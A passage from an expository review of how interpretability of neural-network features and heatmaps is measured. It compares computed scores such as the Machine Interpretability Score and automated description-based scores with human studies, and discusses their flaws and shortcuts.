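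That comparison is useful when a feature's images vary. A feature for balls of every kind might have top images with an average similarity of only 0.37. If the weak images have a similarity of 0.20 to each other and 0.10 to the balls, the difference is 0.37 and p is 0.91. The score is high because the balls, though varied, are more similar to each other than to anything else on the screen.

You can't tell from the model's score whether a feature has two meanings. Suppose half the exemplars are cat faces and half are car fronts, with a similarity of 0.9 within each kind and 0.1 between them. A new cat face then has an average similarity of 0.5 to the exemplars, and with the same weak images p is 0.96, higher than for the balls. A person could also pass by matching the new cat to the old cats, so this isn't a failure of the model. A feature can therefore do very well on the test without having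 a single theme, whether a model or a person takes it.

### Agreement per network and per feature

Zimmermann and colleagues checked the MIS against the human answers from 2023. When they averaged over the tested features in each network and compared the averages, the correlation was 0.98. For individual features, it was 0.80. They estimate that even a perfect measure would reach only about 0.82 for individual features, because the human data has only about thirty answers per feature and is therefore noisy.

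They repeated both comparisons with two older similarity measures, LPIPS and DISTS:

| Similarity measure | Correlation per network | Correlation per feature |
|---|---|---|
| LPIPS | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| DISTS | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| DreamSim | 0.98 | 0.80 |

The three look equally good if they are compared only at the level of whole networks. LPIPS is a mediocre guide to individual features, but its errors cancel out in the average. A high correlation per network therefore allows a researcher to say that people will find one network's features easier than another's, at least for networks like the nine in the study. It doesn't show that a particular explanation is legible, for which the relevant figure is 0.80.

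A correlation of 0.80 is impressive given the noise, and much better than the earlier simulation's AUC of 0.71 would suggest, although the two measures aren't directly comparable. Much of this result is due to DreamSim, which combines several modern vision models. Its developers also tuned it to match people's judgements of which images look alike, so the score still relies a good deal on human judgement, even though it needs no human participants.

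Zimmermann and colleagues then tested whether the MIS could predict people's answers in a new experiment, which gives better evidence than a correlation with old data. They computed the MIS for every feature that people had not already judged in GoogLeNet and a ResNet-50. From each network they took the 42 features with the highest scores, which averaged 0.99, and the 42 with the lowest, which averaged 0.63 in one network and 0.59 in the other. They recruited 236 people on Mechanical Turk to take the forced-choice test on these features.

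People did best on the features with high scores and worst on those with low scores, with the randomly chosen features from 2023 in between. The correlation on the new data was 0.85. High correlations are easier to get when the sample contains only the two extremes, so the 0.80 for randomly chosen features is better evidence of how the model would perform in everyday use. Both results come from the same task with the same kind of participant. They show that the model can stand in for Mechanical Turk workers on the forced-choice test, but not whether someone who passes can also describe the feature or make a better decision with it.

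### What the score finds when nobody has to sit the test

Zimmermann and colleagues scored more than 70 million features in 835 networks without human participants. They estimated that using people would have cost over a billion dollars. The average score per network ranged from about 0.80 to 0.91, and GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate classifiers tended to have lower scores, with a correlation of about −0.5.

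They also followed one network through training. Its MIS was above chance before training, apparently because many of its untrained features depend heavily on colour. It rose to about 0.93 after the first pass through the data, then declined while accuracy kept improving. They guess that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, and later replaces them with more complex ones that are harder for people to follow. If so, a high MIS partly reflects how simple a feature is. A person can predict almost perfectly when a feature that responds to blue will activate, but learns very little about the network by doing so.

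They found no systematic difference between SAE features and a layer's original features in a first, exploratory comparison. Pach and colleagues, by contrast, found much higher MonoSemanticity scores for SAE features than for the original neurons of CLIP. The two studies used different networks and SAEs, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. Still, someone who wants to know whether an SAE would make a vision model easier to understand could reach opposite conclusions depending on which score they read first.

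Zimmermann and colleagues want a version of the score that developers can train networks to improve, but they warn that this could produce models that "ace our metric" while people still can't follow what goes on inside them.

### Scores based on written descriptions

Research on language models uses a different test, in which the model works from a written description. OpenAI researchers introduced it in 2023. They show a language model passages of text along with a feature's activation on each token (a word or part of a word), and the model writes a short description of what the feature responds to. Another model, or the same one in a fresh session, reads the description and predicts the activations on new passages. The automated interpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and real activations.

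In two versions that need less compute, the model answers yes-or-no questions. In detection, it judges whether anything in a passage activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens in the passage are marked, and the model judges whether they fit the description.

*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) points out that the scoring depends heavily on recall, the share of a feature's activations that a description covers, so broad descriptions score well even when they are inaccurate. For example, "animals" covers everything that a parrot feature responds to. The paper also points out that scores barely differ between kinds of SAE, which makes them a poor basis for choosing between designs.

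Chiaburu and colleagues adapted the score to images. The score relies on a language model predicting activations token by token, but images have no text tokens, so they cut each photograph into a grid of sixteen squares and had a captioning model describe the texture, shapes and colours in each. For every SAE feature, they gave a language model the captions and activations, on a scale from 0 to 10, for five of the top images and had it identify the common concept. They then gave it captions for ten more images, five top and five random, and had it predict the activation of each square.

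The language model that takes this test works only from captions, which leave out some of what the images show. Its score depends on the captioner and on its own ability as well as on the feature. With the SAE held fixed, average scores ranged from 0.20 for the smallest language model to 0.35 for one of the middle-sized ones. A low score could therefore mean that the feature is obscure, that the captions omitted the relevant detail, or that the language model wasn't capable enough.

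A high score can mislead as well. A model described one feature, from an SAE trained on photographs of birds, as responding to green vegetation, and the description scored 0.76. But among the squares the model read about before writing the description, a patch of cloudy sky activated the feature as strongly as a leaf and more strongly than grass. Perhaps the feature responds to whatever surrounds the bird. Someone who relied on the description would wrongly expect the feature not to respond to sky, and the high score would give them no reason to doubt the description.

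### A human comparison with two features

To check the score against people, Chiaburu and colleagues ran an online survey with 21 participants. It covered two features from an SAE trained on the bird photographs, one for branches and one for water. Participants looked at five top images with the activations printed over them, simplified to low, medium or high, and wrote down what they thought the feature responded to. Then they filled in the sixteen squares for each of ten new images. The survey was limited to two features because it already took about 25 minutes.

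Most participants found "branches" and "water", as the language model did. Predicting the activations was harder. The participants averaged 0.51 for branches and 0.63 for water, while the model scored 0.66 and 0.88. After excluding six images on which the feature was not active, the researchers found a correlation of 0.62 between the model's and the participants' scores on the other fourteen (95 per cent confidence interval 0.13 to 0.87). They acknowledge that this estimate is imprecise but still take it as evidence that the score captures explanation quality as people perceive it.

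Two features can't support much of a conclusion, because the score is meant to separate legible features from illegible ones and two features allow only one comparison. Water was easier for both the model and people, which would happen half the time by chance. The fourteen images don't make up for this because they all belong to the same two features, and there would be some correlation if the water images were simply easier for both. Both features were also among the most strongly activating ones and had plain, concrete themes. The survey didn't test whether people struggle with a feature that gets a low score.

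Chiaburu and colleagues kept the answers of only sixteen participants. They removed the rest because the descriptions were missing or too vague, such as "I don't know" or "an object part". Like Dreyer and colleagues' filter, this may have excluded careful people who couldn't find a theme.

The model also beat the average participant on both features. This is encouraging about how much information the captions contain, but it suggests that the model's score may overestimate what people will understand.

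The same researchers compared their score with the MonoSemanticity score over 27 combinations of SAE, vision model and dataset, found no correlation, and concluded that no single metric of this kind is enough. They may be right, but this result is weak evidence because they computed the MonoSemanticity score with the preprint's printed formula, which gives rarely firing features a score close to zero. Consistent with this, for every pairing of vision model and dataset, the SAE with about half its features active scored highest, the one with a fifth active came second, and the one with under 1 per cent active came last. The lack of correlation probably has more to do with how often features fire than with how similar their exemplars are.

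### Passing without reading the description

A description-based score assumes that the model succeeds because of the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) shows that the test data can reveal the answers. The evidence concerns language models, and the clearest case comes from Neuronpedia, a public website with SAE features and their scores.

In the fuzzing tests stored there, each passage that activates the feature is a window of 17 tokens cut around the strongest activation, so that activation is nearly always on the ninth token. In passages that don't activate the feature, the program marks tokens by a fixed procedure that almost never picks the ninth. A rule that answers yes whenever the ninth token is marked needs neither the description nor the text. Chen tried this rule on 500 features. Its balanced accuracy, which is the average of the success rates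 on activating and non-activating passages, was 0.979, compared with 0.838 for the language models.

The first figure is somewhat uncertain because Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks. Chen rebuilt them from the program's code and had to infer which version Neuronpedia had used. If the marks in the non-activating passages were placed at random, the rule would score 0.880. A second rule, which only counts the marks and so doesn't depend on their positions, scored 0.969.

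OpenAI's original data has a different weakness, in that it lists the passages that activate a neuron most strongly before the random ones. Predicting activity for the first five passages and none for the rest gives a correlation of 0.227, higher than the 0.160 GPT-4 reached by predicting from the descriptions.

These results don't prove that the language models relied on the ninth token. Chen looked for trials in which that token indicated the wrong answer and found only sixteen per model, and in those the models rarely chose the answer it indicated. But because a rule that ignores the description can score 0.979, a score of 0.838 is no evidence that the description is any good.

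Chen proposes publishing the best score that such a rule can reach on the same items, and checking that the model's score collapses when it is given another feature's description. One commercial model passed this check on passages cut at random points in ordinary text, scoring 0.331 with the right descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. A model can evidently use the descriptions to do the task, but researchers have to show that it has done so.

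The vision studies have run only some of these checks. Borowski and colleagues ran the equivalent check on people by removing the reference images, and accuracy dropped to near chance. Chiaburu and colleagues shuffled the captions, and the average score fell from 0.35 to about −0.01. This shows that the predictions depend on the captions, but not that they depend on the description. Half the images in their test are top images. If five sets of captions mention water and the other five have nothing in common, a model could guess which images are the top ones and give them high numbers without any description. Swapping the descriptions between features would show whether this happens.

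### Leaving the description out

The other approach is to evaluate features without descriptions. In *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) object that a description-based score mixes up how clear the feature is with how well somebody described it. They also doubt that every understandable feature can be described in a sentence. For them, it is enough that a person can grasp the feature intuitively and tell examples that activate it from examples that don't. The paper appeared in 2026 at ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference, as *Evaluating SAE interpretability without generating explanations*.

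Their main test is intruder detection. A person or model sees five short passages, four that activate the feature to a similar degree and one that doesn't, and has to find the odd one out. Guessing would succeed 20 per cent of the time. On 56 features from a small language model, people averaged 65 per cent. Claude Sonnet 3.5's scores on the same test had a rank correlation of 0.85 with theirs. The model mostly did a little worse than people. For judging legibility, this is safer than the opposite error, because people can probably understand a feature that the model understands.

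The choice of model also matters. Llama 3.1 8b, a much smaller language model, found the intruder only 27 per cent of the time, and its scores had a correlation of 0.64 with people's.

Paulo and Belrose also built a test that needs less computation, modelled on the forced-choice test. It uses nearly the same two differences as the MIS, but with passages of text in place of images and a small text encoder in place of DreamSim. Its correlation with people's scores on the intruder task was only 0.48. They suspect that the encoder responds to a passage as a whole and gives too little weight to the tokens that activate the feature. LPIPS had a similar problem with individual image features. The arithmetic of the forced-choice test is easy to reuse in other settings, but each new encoder needs its own comparison with people.

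Paulo and Belrose treat human evaluation as the gold standard and accept a model's verdicts only where they correlate strongly with it. But the people in their study were the authors, who had designed the task and knew what SAE features tend to look like. On a smaller set of 40 features, two human raters' scores correlated at 0.87 with each other. Claude's scores correlated at 0.86 with one rater's and 0.69 with the other's. Each rater answered only three to five questions per feature, so part of that gap may be noise, but the model was still a better stand-in for one rater than for the other, even though both were close to the work.

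## The view that only tests with people show legibility

Paulo and Belrose accepted Claude's scores on the intruder test only after comparing them with people's. Other researchers go further and conclude from this dependence on human answers that only people can show whether an explanation is legible. Legibility depends on the reader and the purpose. A radiologist, her patient and an engineer may see different themes in the same nine X-rays, but a score computed from the X-rays is the same for all three, so it can't show by itself whether any of them has understood. The score may still be a useful proxy, but researchers have to check it against human results for each kind of explanation, task and audience.

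Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, define interpretability as the ability to explain something in terms a human can understand. They argue that people need explanations mainly when nobody can fully specify the goal. Sorting post by postal code needs no explanation, but a bank that wants its loan model to be fair may be unable to list every kind of unfairness in advance, so someone has to look at the model's reasons. This is a problem for purely computed measures of explanations, because if a formula could capture everything the bank cared about, the bank could apply it directly to the loan decisions and wouldn't need the explanation.

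### Three grades of evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim sort evaluations by who takes part and what they do:

| Grade | Who takes part | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Functionally grounded | Nobody | A computed score | Exemplar variability |
| Human-grounded | Usually lay people | A simplified task | Predicting which of two new images activates a feature more |
| Application-grounded | Real users | The real task, or part of it | Doctors diagnosing patients with the model's help |

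In human-grounded tests, participants may choose the better of two explanations, predict the model's output from an explanation, or work out what change to the input would change the output. Participants in Borowski and colleagues' forced-choice test made predictions, while those in Dreyer and colleagues' study judged quality by picking the clearer of two grids. Neither study reached the application-grounded level. For that level, Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend a demanding baseline, the help that people get from an explanation produced by another person for the same task.

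People who hold this view don't reject computed scores. They consider scores most appropriate once human experiments have validated the kind of model or measure in question, but they also allow them for immature methods and where experiments on people would be unethical. So they require the initial evidence to come from people, and accept scores afterwards.

Few researchers test their explanations with people. Suh, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, worked with a librarian to find 18,254 papers with keywords related to explainability or interpretability. Of these, 253 included terms that suggested a human evaluation, and 128 of those (0.7 per cent of the total) had run a human study. A keyword search can miss studies, and many of the 18,254 papers may never have claimed that lay people would understand their explanations.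 Even if the true share were ten times higher, most methods would still not have been tested with people.

### What happens when researchers optimise a score

Simple arithmetic shows how training networks to improve a score could produce what Zimmermann and colleagues feared, models that score well but that people still can't follow. Suppose a feature's score S is the sum of L, its legibility, and E, everything else that raises the score, such as a shared background. If L and E are independent and have variances of 0.64 and 0.36, the correlation between S and L is 0.8, about what the Machine Interpretability Score achieved on individual features. Such a score works well for choosing among existing features, because those with scores two standard deviations above average have an expected legibility 1.6 standard deviations above average.

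Training a new network to raise S is different because the whole increase could come from E, in which case the features would score better but be no more legible than before. The correlation of 0.8 describes features that already existed, so it doesn't show which part will grow under training. With exemplar variability, for instance, a network could improve its score by developing features that respond to near-duplicate photographs. Doshi-Velez and Kim point out that once researchers have turned a proxy into a formula, an optimisation problem remains, so any flaw in the choice of proxy affects the result.

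Topic models in text analysis offer a close precedent. They sort documents into themes and present each theme as a list of its top words, much as researchers present a feature through its top images. The usual computed score, coherence, measures how often those words occur together in a reference collection. Researchers developed it for an older family of models, which newer neural models then outscored. In *Is Automated Topic Model Evaluation Broken?*, Hoyle, Goel and colleagues (2021) compared one leading classical model with two neural ones on two datasets. They had people rate the topics and find an intruder among the top words. The coherence scores showed a winner where the human tests did not.

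This result fits the optimisation argument but doesn't prove it. Researchers first checked coherence on a different kind of model, and that difference alone may explain why coherence stopped agreeing with human judgement on neural topic models. The subject matter could be another limit. *When Numbers Tell Half the Story* (2026) notes that comparisons of topic scores with human judgement have mostly used general texts such as news and Wikipedia, and that technical vocabulary can make automated metrics less reliable.

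Heatmaps provide a more extreme example of a misleading score. *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025), a survey, describes Fake-CAM, which Poppi and colleagues designed to produce absurdly wrong heatmaps. It outscored leading methods on existing metrics. Poppi and colleagues then proposed a new metric on which Fake-CAM does badly. Such a fix only works for failures that someone has already thought of, though a defender of computed scores could reasonably call it progress.

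### Heatmap scores and human performance

Researchers have directly compared computed scores for heatmaps with how well people perform when using them. In *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022) tested whether heatmaps help people predict an image classifier's decisions. They collected data from 1,150 people on Mechanical Turk and analysed the results of the 723 who passed the study's checks.

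Participants studied five images along with the classifier's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new images. They did this three times. Most groups saw heatmaps while studying, each group from one of six methods, but nobody saw any during the test. One group studied without heatmaps, and another saw maps of whatever stands out in a picture, which had nothing to do with the classifier. For each method, the researchers computed

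utility = accuracy after studying with heatmaps / accuracy after studying without them,

and combined the values from the three rounds. A utility above 1 means that the heatmaps helped.

The results depended heavily on the task. In one task, the classifier used the background, such as snow, to tell huskies from wolves. Participants correctly predicted about 62 per cent of its decisions without heatmaps and about 82 per cent with heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a widely used method, which gave Grad-CAM a utility of 1.34. In a task with leaves from two plant families, the best methods had a utility of 1.13. In the last task, with two species of fox that the classifier often confused, no method helped.

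The researchers then looked at Deletion, a standard measure of whether a heatmap is faithful to the model. A program hides the pixels that the heatmap ranks as most important, a few at a time, and records how fast the classifier's confidence falls. Methods that did well on Deletion were not more useful to people. In the husky and leaf tasks, some of the least useful methods had among the best Deletion scores. Each task had only six methods, with about thirty people per method, so the researchers could have missed a modest relation, but probably not a strong one.

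The same study also includes evidence for the other side. Colin, Fel and colleagues suspected that heatmaps fail when viewers already know where to look but need to know what to look for. Learning that the classifier uses a fox's ears doesn't help if both species have similar ears. To test this, they used LPIPS to measure how similar the highlighted regions were between the two categories. The more similar the regions were, the less useful the heatmaps tended to be. A computed score therefore tracked human performance, but the researchers chose that score based on the human results. Much of the pattern also comes from the foxes, where every method had high similarity and none was useful, so the score may be better at identifying difficult tasks than good explanations.

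In *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) gave 320 lay participants the more practical task of deciding whether a classifier's label for an image was right. All of them saw the classifier's confidence. Some also saw a heatmap, and others saw the three most similar training photographs from the category the classifier had chosen. On a mix of everyday images, some altered to fool the classifier, participants were right 72.4 per cent of the time with the confidence alone, 72.6 and 73.9 per cent with the two heatmap methods, and 76.1 per cent with the photographs. A heatmap that marked the most prominent object and ignored the classifier did about as well as those two methods, at 72.1 per cent.

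The study also tested three common heatmap scores that measure how well the highlighted area matches a hand-drawn box around the object. For Grad-CAM on everyday images, the scores' correlations with participants' accuracy were between 0.15 and 0.22. In every other comparison, including all those on dog-breed photographs, the correlations were between −0.12 and 0.07.

These correlations are low partly because the human data is noisy. Each image had, on average, only about two scored answers for each kind of help. If people's true accuracy averaged 80 per cent and had a standard deviation of 20 points across images, even a perfect score would reach a correlation of only about 0.63. The observed 0.22 would then correspond to about 0.35 without the noise, which is still weak. The comparison also used only images that the classifier had labelled correctly, so participants were right whenever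 they accepted the label. The correlations therefore don't show whether explanations with better scores help people catch the classifier's mistakes.

### The same fragments for people and a network

In *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, Müller, Thoß and colleagues gave people and a network the same task. They took sixty photographs of objects, indoor scenes and landscapes, and masked all but the most important 5 per cent of each. Two sets of fragments came from people, one based on where they had looked and the other on outlines they had drawn. The other two sets came from Grad-CAM and XRAI, heatmap methods used to explain a network trained to recognise scenes.

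In the stricter of two experiments, 24 people read a word such as "windmill", then saw a fragment and decided whether the two matched. Wrong words always came from a similar category, such as "lighthouse". The network classified the same fragments, and its answer counted as correct if the right category was among its top five out of 365.

| Source of the fragment | People's errors, objects | People's errors, indoor scenes | Network correct, objects | Network correct, indoor scenes |
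|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze | 4.0% | 6.2% | 35% | 0% |
| Drawing | 4.2% | 9.0% | 80% | 0% |
| Grad-CAM | 15.0% | 6.0% | 30% | 0% |
| XRAI | 7.5% | 16.2% | 50% | 0% |

Müller and colleagues conclude that people and the network largely agreed about the two heatmap methods. They did agree on objects, which were easier for both to recognise with XRAI. For landscapes, the network recognised three of twenty Grad-CAM fragments and no XRAI fragments. People also did better with Grad-CAM, but the network's result rests on very few images. On indoor scenes, the network failed completely until the researchers enlarged the fragments. It then did better with XRAI, the method with which people had made by far the most errors. People never saw the enlarged fragments, so this result doesn't clearly contradict theirs, but it makes the agreement look less general.

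Participants and the network differed most clearly on the fragments made by people. For objects, participants did equally well with gaze and drawing fragments, while the network did far better with drawing fragments. Müller and colleagues suspect that the scattered blobs in the gaze fragments hurt the network's performance, whereas people could ignore them. Someone who used the network as a stand-in for viewers would have wrongly concluded that the gaze fragments were hard for people to read.

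They also had 32 participants rate how well each fragment showed its category, and the ratings closely followed performance. For objects, XRAI averaged 8.6 out of 10 and Grad-CAM 6.7. For indoor scenes, XRAI averaged 4.5 and Grad-CAM 7.2. People's opinions can evidently be a good guide to their performance, at least when they have just done the task and know the correct answer. The study didn't include full, unmasked images, so it compares sources of fragments and doesn't show whether heatmaps are useful at all.

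### Newer heatmap studies and ConEx

*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that scores such as Deletion depend on how finely the program divides the image, what it puts in place of the hidden parts, and whether it tracks confidence in the predicted or the correct category. It also recalls that some methods produce much the same heatmap even when the model's parameters change, which viewers can't detect by inspecting the picture. A test with people can show that they understood an explanation, but researchers still need to examine the model to find out whether the explanation is true.

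Some studies meant to consider users still don't measure what users can do. *Rethinking Saliency Maps* (2025) starts from questions a user might ask, such as why a model chose "sports car" over "convertible". Its four new metrics all measure how the model's predictions respond to changes in the image, and none requires a user to answer the question. For *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps* (2026), 65 graduate students rated whether heatmaps gave them enough information to understand a decision and whether they trusted it. The ratings are opinions, and the students all had at least a year's experience in computer vision.

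Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) claim in *ConEx* that their method succeeds on both expert-side metrics and legibility to end users. The method has a language model list visual attributes of a category, such as "yellow beak", finds them in images, and builds a heatmap from the attributes that matter to the classifier. On ImageNet photographs with a ResNet50, it scored 8.5 on Deletion, where lower is better, against 9.5 for the best competing heatmap. On Insertion, which reveals the most important pixels first and measures how fast confidence rises, it scored 59.1 against 58.0.

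Its main human test measured performance. Each of 58 participants saw an image with one concept highlighted and chose the match from five sets of examples. They could pick up to three sets or none. They also reported which concepts they recognised and described those in one or two words. The comparison was with ACE and MCD, two other methods that explain a classifier through concepts:

| Method | Correct matches | Concepts recognised | Concept insertion (higher is better) | Concept deletion (lower is better) |
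|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58% | 50% | 44.9 | 10.8 |
| MCD | 34% | 62% | 48.2 | 9.6 |
| ConEx | 72% | 70% | 51.2 | 8.7 |

ConEx came first on every measure, which is evidence that faithful explanations can also be easy for people to follow. In a separate survey, participants gave its sets of concepts average ratings between 7.9 and 8.5 out of 10 for clarity, meaning and fit with the category. The survey measured opinion and did not include ratings of another method for comparison.

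The matching task is similar to the human tests of exemplars, and participants could solve it by finding the examples that looked most like the highlighted part. They never predicted the classifier's decision or judged whether it was right. If a response counted as correct whenever it included the right set, someone who always picked three sets at random would also have been right 60 per cent of the time. Because ConEx starts from attributes that already have names, it has an advantage when people have to describe a concept in a word or two.

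ConEx beat ordinary heatmaps on the computed scores and beat other concept methods in a test with people, but that test didn't include heatmaps. The results therefore don't show that people find ConEx easier to understand than the heatmaps it is supposed to improve on.

The other two methods, MCD and ACE, show why the computed scores couldn't have replaced the participants. MCD did better on both concept scores, but people matched its concepts correctly far less often than ACE's. They recognised more of MCD's concepts, although that difference wasn't statistically significant.

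### Cost, noise and generalisation

The cost of human studies, the usual objection to this view, depends on how many things need testing. Colin, Fel and colleagues paid participants $1.40 each and estimated that evaluating one heatmap method on one task costs about $50, which almost any laboratory could afford. Testing every feature in a network would cost much more, as Zimmermann and colleagues' estimates for the forced-choice test show. Application-grounded studies are more expensive still, because doctors cost more per hour than volunteers, and experiments on people usually need ethical approval.

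Small human studies are also noisy. In the first experiment by Müller and colleagues, one participant made 40 to 45 per cent errors on three kinds of indoor fragment, while the others averaged under 4 per cent. Without his data, Grad-CAM fragments would have been significantly worse than drawn ones and significantly better than XRAI fragments, but with his data included neither difference was significant. The researchers saw no good reason to exclude him, and their second experiment confirmed only the difference between Grad-CAM and drawn fragments. Online studies have further problems. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't tell what else participants were doing during the study, and estimated that prior knowledge of the categories accounted for one to six percentage points of accuracy.

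Crowd workers are also a proxy for end users. Someone paid $1.40 to predict a classifier's decisions about huskies has little at stake and isn't responsible for patients, as a clinician would be. Anyone who objects to computed scores because they leave out the end user should be just as cautious about human-grounded tests, which replace both the user and the task with more convenient ones.

The most serious objection to this view is that a well-validated score may generalise better than one small study. Results from tests with people can change completely from task to task. Of the six methods, Grad-CAM was the most useful for huskies and the least useful for foxes. In Nguyen and colleagues' study, similar photographs lowered people's accuracy on dog breeds from 61.7 to 57.2 per cent when the mix included altered images. But when the researchers excluded the altered images and weighted the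 rest by how often each kind occurs in practice, the photographs gave the best result of any method. A laboratory that had run only one of these tests could easily have recommended the wrong explanation.

For another feature in a similar network, the Machine Interpretability Score is probably a better guide to how people would do on the forced-choice test than a new study with twenty participants. This applies only to performance on that test.

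To find out how far results carry over from one task to another, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagine a table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns, where each cell records how well people did. If tasks with the same time pressure or the same kind of user had similar rows, researchers could predict the results for a new task without testing every method on it. Each cell requires an expensive test in a real application, so they propose using cheaper experiments with simplified tasks to check which tasks belong together.

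## Whether seeing a common theme is the same as understanding the feature

A human study supports a computed score only for the ability it tested. Pach and colleagues asked people to pick the more similar and focused of two sets of images, and concluded that the MonoSemanticity score aligns well with "human perception of similarity". That is a fair summary, but elsewhere they describe the same result as agreement with the human interpretation of monosemanticity. This is a stronger claim, because a set of images can look focused on one thing while the feature responds to another.

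Other studies also ask viewers for an impression. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) showed visualizations of features to 16 students with no special knowledge of this research and asked them to answer yes, maybe or no to whether each feature was interpretable. *VITAL* used a single five-point rating to cover both how well a picture matched its reference images and how interpretable it was. In either study, a viewer who settled on the wrong theme could give the same answer as one who found the right theme.

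Viewers may not object to irrelevant content. In *When more precision is worse* (2026), people rated sets of images that kept one aspect of the scene constant or varied it. Although the background was irrelevant, keeping it constant rather than varying it changed the ratings of 40 of the 59 participants by less than five points out of 100. Of the rest, 14 preferred a constant background and five preferred a varied one. If the exemplars for the stingray feature all had the same sandy seabed, ratings like these wouldn't show whether viewers took the sand to be part of the feature.

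To find out whether viewers have understood the feature, researchers need a task with right and wrong answers. The forced-choice test is one, but Colin and colleagues found that people can beat chance on it while learning very little about the feature.

### Passing by elimination

The test shows viewers a feature's weakest images as well as its strongest. In one trial that Colin and colleagues reproduce, the weak images make it obvious that the feature isn't a corn detector. A viewer can use that to rule out the wrong query, even though it is hard to say what the strong images have in common.

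To measure how much this helps, they reran the test on two networks from the 2023 study by Zimmermann and colleagues, a ResNet-50 and a ViT-B/32. They replaced the strongest images with images ranked around 25,000th out of 50,000, which carry almost no information about what activates the feature, so participants should have scored 50 per cent. With the ResNet-50, 62 people scored 60.0 per cent over 2,480 trials (95 per cent confidence interval 58.1 to 62.0). With the ViT-B/32, 46 people scored 53.6 per cent over 1,840 trials (51.3 to 55.9). Borowski and colleagues had found accuracy near chance when they removed all the reference images, so the weak images probably account for the accuracy above 50 per cent.

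| | ResNet-50 | ViT-B/32 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy with the strongest images | 83% | 80% |
| Accuracy with mid-ranked images | 60.0% | 53.6% |
| Difference | 23 points | 26 points |
| Difference as a share of the room for improvement | 58% | 57% |

Zimmermann and colleagues had reported the ResNet-50 as slightly easier to interpret. After subtracting each network's own baseline, Colin and colleagues put the ViT-B/32 ahead, by 27 points to 23. (The rounded figures give 26.) But subtraction puts the ResNet-50 at a disadvantage, because a network with a baseline of 60 per cent can't gain more than 40 points. Suppose instead that viewers understand the feature on a share k of the trials and do no better than the baseline b on the rest. Their accuracy is then a = k + (1 − k)b, and so

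k = (a − b) / (1 − b).

This gives nearly equal scores, 0.58 for the ResNet-50 and 0.57 for the ViT-B/32, so the reversal depends on which correction one uses. The original ranking is no more reliable, since a three-point lead means little when the baselines differ by six points.

Elimination also raises the Machine Interpretability Score, the automated version of the test. In the earlier example of the feature that responds to balls of every kind, the weak images had a similarity of 0.20 to each other and 0.10 to the balls, and the model chose correctly with a probability of 0.91. If the strong images were replaced with mid-ranked ones equally similar to both queries, their terms would cancel, leaving 0.20 − 0.10 = 0.10. Dividing by 0.16, as the published scores seem to require, gives a probability of 0.65, so the model would still perform well above chance without any information about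 balls.

Knowing what a feature ignores tells a user something about it, but this is of limited use outside the test. A radiologist looking at a scan, for example, doesn't have a second one to compare it with that is guaranteed to lack the feature.

### Clicking on a feature and describing it

Colin and colleagues had people click on a feature in a new photograph or describe it in a sentence, so that they couldn't answer by ruling out wrong options.

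The features came from SAEs trained on six vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches. Two of these, the small ViT-S and the larger ViT-B, learned from labelled photographs. The other four, DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, are foundation models, meaning models trained on very large collections of data for general use. To compare features with similar roles, the researchers took one photograph from each of 559 broad categories and picked the three features that mattered most to each model's classification of it. This gave 1,677 click trials per model, covering 545 to 1,305 different features. For the descriptions, they used about 300 features per model.

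About 440 native English speakers were recruited on Prolific, a site for paid research participants. The analysis covered some 13,400 responses from the 377 who got at least four of six practice trials right, passed all four attention checks and finished in a normal time.

To score a click, the researchers compute a heatmap of the new photograph. Let p be the share of the heatmap's pixels with a value no higher than the one at the clicked spot, and let m be the same share for the heatmap's average value. The score is

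s = 0.5 × p / m, if p is below m;

s = 0.5 + 0.5 × (p − m) / (1 − m), otherwise.

Suppose a feature responds to one small spot, so that 80 per cent of the pixels fall below the average and m = 0.8. A click on a pixel hotter than 95 per cent of the others (p = 0.95) scores 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.15 / 0.2, or 0.875. A click just outside the spot, at p = 0.7, scores 0.5 × 0.7 / 0.8, or 0.44. For a more diffuse feature with m = 0.5, the same two values of p would score 0.95 and 0.70.

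The researchers describe a score of 0.5 as chance, but that is the score for clicking on a pixel of average heat. Random clicking would average 0.75 − 0.5m, which is 0.50 for the diffuse feature and 0.35 for the concentrated one. The scoring therefore slightly penalizes features that respond to a small spot.

A viewer who has understood nothing will probably click on the main object rather than at random. That guess could often be right, because the researchers chose features that mattered for recognising the object. They could have measured the effect of such guessing by repeating their control, which replaced the exemplars with mid-ranked images, but they report no such test for clicks.

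The descriptions are scored on plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is how well a description fits the exemplars. CLIP turns the description and a small crop around the hottest point of each of the nine photographs into vectors, and the score is the average cosine similarity between the description's vector and those of the crops. Agreement is how similar different people's descriptions of the same feature are, as measured by a language encoder.

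| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement | Confidence (1–5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 | 3.43 |
| ViT-B | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 | 3.41 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 | 3.38 |

The click scores are medians multiplied by 100. ViT-B, the supervised model of the same size as the four foundation models, scored higher than all of them on clicks, plausibility and agreement. The models ranked similarly on clicking and describing, although the two tasks are quite different, with correlations of 0.80 to 0.84 between the three measures.

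The middle of the ranking is less secure than the ends. When the researchers rescored the same clicks with a different kind of heatmap, ViT-B stayed first and DINOv2 and SigLIP stayed last. But ViT-B's lead over the best foundation model shrank from about six points to one and a half, and ViT-S fell from second place to fourth.

### A computed score for human answers

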